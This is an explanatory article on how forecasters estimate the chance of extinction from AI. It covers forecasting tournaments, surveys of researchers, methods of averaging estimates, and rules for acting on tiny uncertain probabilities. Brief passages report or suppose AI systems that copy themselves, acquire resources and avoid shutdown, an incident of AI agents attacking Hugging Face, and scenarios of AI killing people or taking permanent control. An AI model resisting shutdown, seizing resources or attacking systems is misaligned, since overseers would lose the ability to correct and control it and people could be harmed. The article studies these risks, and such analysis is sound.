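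A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. An insurer estimating a driver's accident risk can look at other drivers in the same city, and choosing different data might change the answer by about 20 per cent. For extinction from AI, people have suggested extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps estimate the chance that somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

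Even thousands of past cases are little help in forecasting an event far larger than any of them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal used a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to a death toll of all humanity gave a three in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But the pattern had held only over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and titotal had to extend it a further ten-millionfold. A slight departure from the pattern could make the estimate 1,000 times smaller, so titotal advises against taking it very seriously.

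A good theory can partly make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

There is no equally well-tested theory for AI. Some researchers try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by estimating when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the brain's power differ by orders of magnitude and modest changes in the assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Even if researchers predicted the date correctly, they still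 wouldn't know whether people would lose control of the AI.

Even a good record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster on a very different kind of question. If someone who had correctly called many elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is similarly remote from the questions on which forecasters have shown skill.

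Some researchers avoid the long wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. In real-world tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would work for extinction, because it assumes forecasters who try harder will get closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, forecasters may score better by copying a published median.

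Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that restrict people's freedom because of an extinction probability that nobody can justify to those people. They do not object to extinction forecasts as academic research or as a help in private decisions, and they think forecasts of AI's progress can be useful to governments. They prefer policies that do some good even if the extinction risk is negligible.

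### Is no number better than a bad one?

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments will rely on some judgement of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one than a number, since people disagree widely about what such words mean.

They also argue that forecasts can be informative without a good reference class. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, picked out afterwards, and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and learn from many earlier invasions.

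Numbers also make it easier to catch people contradicting themselves. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happens, she cannot consistently raise her extinction estimate above one in 10,000. If she raises it far above that, at least one of her original numbers did not reflect what she believed.

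However, consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. These replies give reasons why stating probabilities is useful, but no reason to choose 10 per cent over 0.1 per cent.

The same uncertainty applies to low estimates, yet Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters or safety researchers. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15 per cent estimate as optimistic, they wrote that it would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as optimistic. That implies a threshold of about 0.015 per cent, which needs as much justification as Hubinger's 10 per cent.

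Narayanan and Kapoor say they examine only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people. This may be a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. It is a separate question how to act when neither high nor low estimates are reliable.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

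Forecasts of extinction from AI often look ten or more years ahead. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past forecasts of that length to learn how far to trust new ones. He found little he could use, because many forecasts were too vague to judge and few included probabilities. Sometimes the information needed to check a forecast was secret, or a government agency might have stopped collecting it. He also usually had no simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that nothing would change, so he could not tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

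The psychologist Philip Tetlock, with Karvetski and other colleagues, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the next five, ten and 25 years (*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, 2024). Accuracy tends to decline as forecasters look further ahead, but they found that the rate of decline varies.

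A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives some of the scores on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, even for forecasts 25 years ahead. On borders, neither group scored above 0.86, even for forecasts five years ahead. In these studies, the subject of a forecast could therefore affect accuracy more than its time horizon.

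These scores are less encouraging for AI forecasts than they look. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance, but AI is changing quickly. The scale also measures only whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not. If a forecaster divided all her probabilities by ten, her score would stay the same. A tenfold error would be serious in an estimate of extinction risk, where the size of the number matters most.

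Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The sample was small, and most of the predictions were informal and vaguely worded. The failure of past predictions cannot show that human-level AI will always remain 20 years away, and in recent years many forecasters have moved their dates closer.

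Sarma and colleagues also suggest that people who forecast short-range events well may not be good at forecasting AGI, because someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on a vaguely defined event decades away. AI researchers know the subject but may lack forecasting skill, while superforecasters have that skill but may lack knowledge of AI. Because no AGI forecasts have been resolved, there is no good way to decide how much weight to give each group.

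Some people see a warning in a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated existential risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to be persuasive. Their disagreement shows that at least one group was wrong about AI, but it doesn't show which, so the superforecasters' skill might still have carried over to these forecasts.

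A forecast can also change what happens. If a warning leads a government to prevent a disaster, the forecaster may look wrong. Judging her fairly would require knowing what would have happened without the warning.

### How averaging changes the answer

When forecasters disagree, researchers often combine their answers, and the method they choose can change the result more than tenfold. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people interested in the subject. Assuming that somebody builds AGI, they estimated the chance of each of six steps, similar to Carlsmith's, that end in an out-of-control AI causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe.

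Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took one person's answer to each step at random and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent were at or above 50 per cent. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying $n$ odds together and taking the $n$th root. This mean corresponds to a probability of 1.6 per cent.

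A smaller example shows why low results are so common. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and for each step half of the experts estimate a probability of 10 per cent and half estimate 90 per cent. Multiplying the estimates in each of the four possible combinations gives 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Three of the four results are low because the product is high only when both estimates are high. The arithmetic mean of the results is 25 per cent, but the median is 9 per cent.

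A person trying to maximise expected value should use the ordinary mean to average the probabilities she is unsure between. Suppose a bet pays her $80 if she wins and costs her $20 if she loses, and she thinks her chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent. The ordinary mean is 25 per cent, at which the bet gains $5 on average. If she used the geometric mean of the odds, she would put her chance at about 9 per cent and wrongly refuse the bet.

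Combining different people's forecasts is harder. If several equally well-informed people disagree, there are reasons to use the geometric mean of their odds, which limits the effect of one very high answer when the rest are low. But one extremely low answer can pull the result close to zero. If two people say 10 per cent and a third says one in a billion, the ordinary mean is 6.7 per cent, the median is 10 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.02 per cent.

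Bates accepts that the ordinary mean and the median of the simulations are both higher than 1.6 per cent, but considers the spread of results more important than any single figure. Bates takes this spread to show that we probably live in a low-risk world. But each simulated "world" mixes several people's opinions, so the fact that half are low-risk mostly reflects disagreement among the 42 people whose opinions were used.

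The simulations also treat a person's answers about different steps as unrelated, although someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think dangerous AI is hard to contain. As in the multiple-stage fallacy, this can make the average risk estimate too low.

Even one person's estimate of "1 per cent" can be ambiguous. She might think the risk is close to 1 per cent, or she might be 90 per cent sure that it is one in a million and 10 per cent sure that it is 10 per cent. In the second case, her mean is still about 1 per cent, but her median is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor note that common scoring rules reward her for reporting the mean, even if most people would consider the median closer to her belief. Research that settled whether the risk was one in a million or 10 per cent would be especially valuable in the second case, and Bates urges funders to pay for more of this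 kind of work.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. When researchers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". According to titotal, the median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. Surveying more people would not show which version of the question gave the better answer.

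Forecasters can also share a mistaken idea of modesty. In an example from titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of one at 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes his about 700 times too high. If everyone in a survey reasoned like him, their average would be just as wrong.

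### What a usable forecast should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that publish only the totals. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how the outcome would change under different policies. For example, a forecast may put the risk from asteroids very low because it assumes people would deflect a dangerous one. If a government cancelled its deflection programme because of that forecast, the forecast would no longer be right.

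The checklist below combines their advice with what a reader needs to score or average a forecast. The last column applies the checklist to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate.

| A forecaster should disclose | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| The exact event | AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe; extinction is not required |
| The deadline | 2070 |
| The probability and how uncertain it is | About 5 per cent, with low and high versions of about 1 and 40 per cent |
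| How anyone could check it | Partly checkable: people would notice $1 trillion of damage, but could not confirm that a loss of power was permanent |
| The evidence and reasoning | Six premises with arguments for each, though the numbers are his own judgement |
| Whose opinions it includes and how they were combined | One person's, multiplied step by step |
| The forecaster's record on similar questions | None, since nobody has a record on this kind of event |
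| What it assumes about precautions | Some warnings and restraint, with no separate figure for each policy |
| What would change it | New evidence about any of the six premises |

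## What have forecasters predicted, and how accurate have they been?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but many of the people who have estimated its probability also made short-range forecasts about AI, and some of the outcomes are now known. The largest collection of these forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and Karger and colleagues analysed.

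### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, made up of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related threats. It usually reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but one of its posts reverses those figures. The reversed figures fit better with the institute's table of AI forecasts, which lists 88 superforecasters.

Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. For dates after 2030, it judged accuracy by reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict one another's forecasts.

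The table gives the median forecasts from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

| Threat and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
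| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Even the experts put extinction by 2050 at about 1 per cent, far below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade.

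Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in their answers after the tournament to a question about dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar suggests they may have considered AI underfunded at the time.

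The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they didn't risk being embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. As support, the researchers point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

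The format probably hindered debate. In comments on the announcement, participants described arguing in slow online threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and concern about extinction from AI is common in that movement.

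Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of experts. This favours the lower estimates if skill at predicting people's forecasts carries over to predicting events. But the experts' figure comes from only five people, and the superforecasters' overall advantage came from predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and know what its members think.

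### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. Four of them were about tests on which AI systems did better than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to each result, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
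|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

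The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but it is hard to say by how much. The four results all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one success for the experts than to four. If they were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance.

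Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such a record is little evidence about extinction, because a rule that assumes no change would correctly predict humanity's survival every year until extinction happened.

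Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk. The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

One commenter on the 2023 announcement noted that several forecasters with strong records elsewhere, such as the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted to relying on a very small sample and to already holding similar views.

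### From faster AI to extinction

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this does not necessarily mean that they underestimated extinction risk by as much. Their answers to a later question can help test this. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause.

| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 |
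|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts (21 for the first question, 23 for the second) | 2% | 6% |

If AGI by 2070 were certain, the superforecasters' reasoning would imply about a 1 per cent chance of extinction. That is more than four times their original figure but only a sixth of what the experts gave on the same assumption, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after somebody builds AGI.

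At that point an AI, or somebody using one, would still have to kill nearly everyone. Participants with low estimates pointed to the logistics, the difficulty of reaching people in remote places, and people's ability to defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that AI systems might fight one another and kill people in the process, or make the Earth too cold to live on, and that an attack might only have to succeed once. None of the four AI results in the 2025 check tests these claims, since an AI's ability to win a mathematics medal, for example, doesn't show that it has the means to kill people.

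The error about AI progress may still matter for the later steps. If superforecasters misjudged AI because they generally expect the world to change slowly, they may also overestimate how much time governments will have to respond. But the experts who came closer on AI were further off on carbon capture, so accuracy on one technology does not make someone a good judge of technological change in general, let alone of how a disaster would unfold.

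### The sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters who had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

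The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposing groups held video calls every two weeks and tried to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This outcome was narrower than Carlsmith's permanent loss of power, because it would not normally include a world in which AI ruled over billions of living people.

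The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed greatly about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

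They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors does not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also differed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100. Their median answers were 1 per cent and 32 per cent.

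The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. Many sceptics therefore expected serious trouble but thought it would come much later. Several objected to the idea that they were unconcerned, and one said that even 1 per cent was a high risk.

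The two groups reached these numbers from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and feared the same would happen to people once AI was much more capable than them.

### Which events would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

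Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, partly because people rarely expect to change their minds. If a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that would add 0.9 points to her estimate, it contributes only 0.009 points to the change she expects, even though the event would be important evidence for her if it happened.

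An example in the report shows how a fairly informative question would affect a concerned person who starts at 25 per cent. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, his estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7 per cent. His expected estimate is unchanged:

$$0.2\times 6.2\%+0.8\times 29.7\%=25\%$$

The groups mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and a war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. Sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI seeking power in a harmful way. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, would have made little difference to either group, but both would have taken notice if people they trusted changed their minds.

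These forecasts date from three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was the general kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but it fell well short of the METR finding described above.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups since 2016, but without months of discussion or rewards for accuracy. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

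These figures include cases in which AI takes permanent control but leaves people alive. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, but their question excluded such cases and had a deadline.

The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a little over a year later, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The doubling exaggerates the change because people tend to choose round numbers, so a few answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 per cent. If a couple of dozen of them had given lower answers, the combined median would have been below 10 per cent. In 2023, the median was already either 5 or 10 per cent depending on the version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

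Wording mattered even more for dates. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. Both of AI Impacts' definitions concern what machines can do, whether or not employers use them. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts could not fully account for it.

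AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Among those who answered, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but this figure could be far off for the whole group if the 90 per cent who didn't reply have different views. If only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have put the risk that high, the share among everyone invited would be 32 per cent. If 60 per cent would have, the share would be 59 per cent.

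Nobody knows whether the sample is biased toward worried or optimistic researchers. Worried researchers may be keener to answer questions about AI's dangers, but Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

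The average answer can depend heavily on who is asked, and one survey is an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event began. Changes to the wording and the later date may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are not typical of the public.

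### The 2026 expert panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. It asked them to imagine different rates of AI progress up to 2030, from a slow scenario in which AI is only a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

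| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12 per cent that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming any particular pace. The two groups contained different people, so the difference does not show that experts have become less worried. The panel's answers suggest that the pace of progress matters a great deal. Participants explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, though some thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed 10 per cent of humanity.

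Superforecasters were at least as concerned as experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into essential services such as power and water.

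Forecasts of "catastrophe" can therefore sound alarming or reassuring depending on the threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But their examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. In the institute's surveys, a catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths, and a purely financial disaster would not count.

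Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked soon. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The next large group of tournament questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

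## How should an uncertain catastrophe be weighed against a certain harm?

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A relief programme is certain to spare 10,000 people a serious harm, such as being wrongfully arrested and losing their job as a result. A safety programme would cut the risk of human extinction by an unknown amount, somewhere between zero and one in a million. Better forecasting won't narrow that range much, because nobody can test extinction probabilities against outcomes. The choice therefore depends heavily on the government's rule for acting on uncertain probabilities.

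Comparing the programmes requires a judgement about how bad the serious harm is. If we count each such harm as one-tenth as bad as a death, the relief programme is worth 1,000 lives. That weight is invented, like the other figures in the example, and doubling it would double what the safety programme has to achieve.

### Expected value and the mugger

If only the eight billion people now alive count, the safety programme saves between zero and 8,000 lives in expectation. It has the higher expected value if it cuts the risk by more than one in eight million. A government that thought every value in the range equally likely would use the midpoint, one in two million, and expect to save 4,000 lives. Counting the 100 trillion lives of an Earth-bound future lowers the break-even point to one in 100 billion, and counting Bostrom's $10^{52}$ lives lowers it to one in $10^{49}$.

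At that last figure, hardly any evidence could count against the safety programme. Yudkowsky named this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 days on average and give up only one.

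Pascal had a better answer earlier in the conversation. He gave the mugger perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of coming back with ten times the money, but a much lower chance of coming back with 2,000 times, because he doubted that the man had so much. If the probability falls faster than the promised amount grows, bigger promises have lower expected value. The mugger avoids this by making Pascal state a single probability that he will keep any promise, before naming the amount.

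*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. A government that funded the safety programme for the sake of $10^{52}$ lives, whatever the evidence, would find it hard to explain why it should not also buy him the pint.

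### Ignoring very small chances

One defence is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold just above one in a million, the relief programme wins however many lives are at stake. A threshold of one in 10 million makes no difference to a government that counts only people alive now, because it already requires a cut in risk of at least one in eight million. But for a government that counts 100 trillion future lives, it moves the break-even point from one in 100 billion to one in 10 million.

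Ignoring risks below a probability threshold is a problem because people can divide a risk into parts as small as they like. A thousand safety programmes that each cut the risk by one in two million would together cut it by one in 2,000. A government with a threshold of one in a million would reject every programme, even though it would want the combined reduction. The forum post *Most* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* makes the same point about crossing the road. It roughly estimates that each crossing without looking both ways carries an eight in a million risk of injury. Somebody who did this once a day for 60 years would have about a 16 per cent chance of injury.

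Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that a rule of ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold also depends on how finely outcomes are divided. An even chance of ten happy years can count as one likely outcome, or as countless slightly different lives that each fall below the threshold. Their repaired rule sets aside only the best and worst possible outcomes, up to a small total probability, and uses them just to break ties.

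If the government applies the repaired rule to humanity's whole future, the safety programme may rank higher after all. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is too likely to ignore as an extreme outcome, so even a tiny reduction in that chance keeps almost all its value. The reduction loses almost all its value if the chance is one in 10 million and the threshold for ignoring outcomes is higher than that. Petra Kosonen also argues that discounting small probabilities need not defeat longtermism, according to the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

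### Shrinking a weak estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to an earlier step, taking a rough estimate at face value. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. A beer-rating website accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each set at the average rating of 3.66 stars. That method gives the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

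For charities, Karnofsky proposed combining the estimate with a prior, meaning what a person would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If both follow a bell curve, the result is an average that gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

$$\text{adjusted estimate}=\frac{m/\sigma_0^2+X/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+1/\sigma^2}$$

Here $m$ is the prior's mean and $\sigma_0$ its standard deviation, while $X$ is the estimate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its error. (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.)

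Suppose the government's prior for programmes at this price has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The relief programme's estimate stays at 1,000 lives because its effect is certain. The safety programme's estimate of 4,000 lives shrinks to fewer than 1,000 if the standard deviation of its error is above about 1,700, and to 235 if that standard deviation is 4,000, as large as the estimate.

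Bigger claims with equally poor support end up with even lower adjusted estimates. Counting 100 trillion future lives raises the estimate to 50 million lives, but if the error is also 50 million, the adjusted estimate is 0.02 of a life. This deals with the mugger, because his offer loses value as he promises more without evidence.

However, that result depends on a bell-shaped prior, which gives enormous benefits practically no probability. GiveWell notes that the same analysis can be done on a logarithmic scale. If a typical programme saves 100 lives, and the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain on that scale, the estimate of 50 million falls only to a median of about 70,000, and the safety programme comes out far ahead. Karnofsky concedes that any particular prior is hard to justify. He could not say whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with all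 health charities or with charity in general.

The adjustment gives a charity a reason to produce evidence. If donors chose the highest unadjusted estimate, a charity would gain by announcing a large number and withholding any evidence that might lower it.

### Unknown odds and irreversible losses

Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix. This dislike of unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion. A government that was extremely averse to ambiguity would judge each programme by the worst probability in its range. It would then value the safety programme at nothing and choose relief. A milder rule splits the weight between the worst case and the best. Under that rule, the government would choose the safety programme unless it gave the worst case more than 87.5 per cent of the weight.

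The strict rule gives the opposite answer if the government cares about humanity's prospects and not just about what its own money achieves. Suppose the safety programme removes one part in 100,000 of the extinction risk, and that risk is somewhere between zero and 10 per cent. The worst case for humanity is a 10 per cent risk, which is also where the programme achieves its largest reduction, one in a million. A government trying to make the worst case less bad would choose the safety programme.

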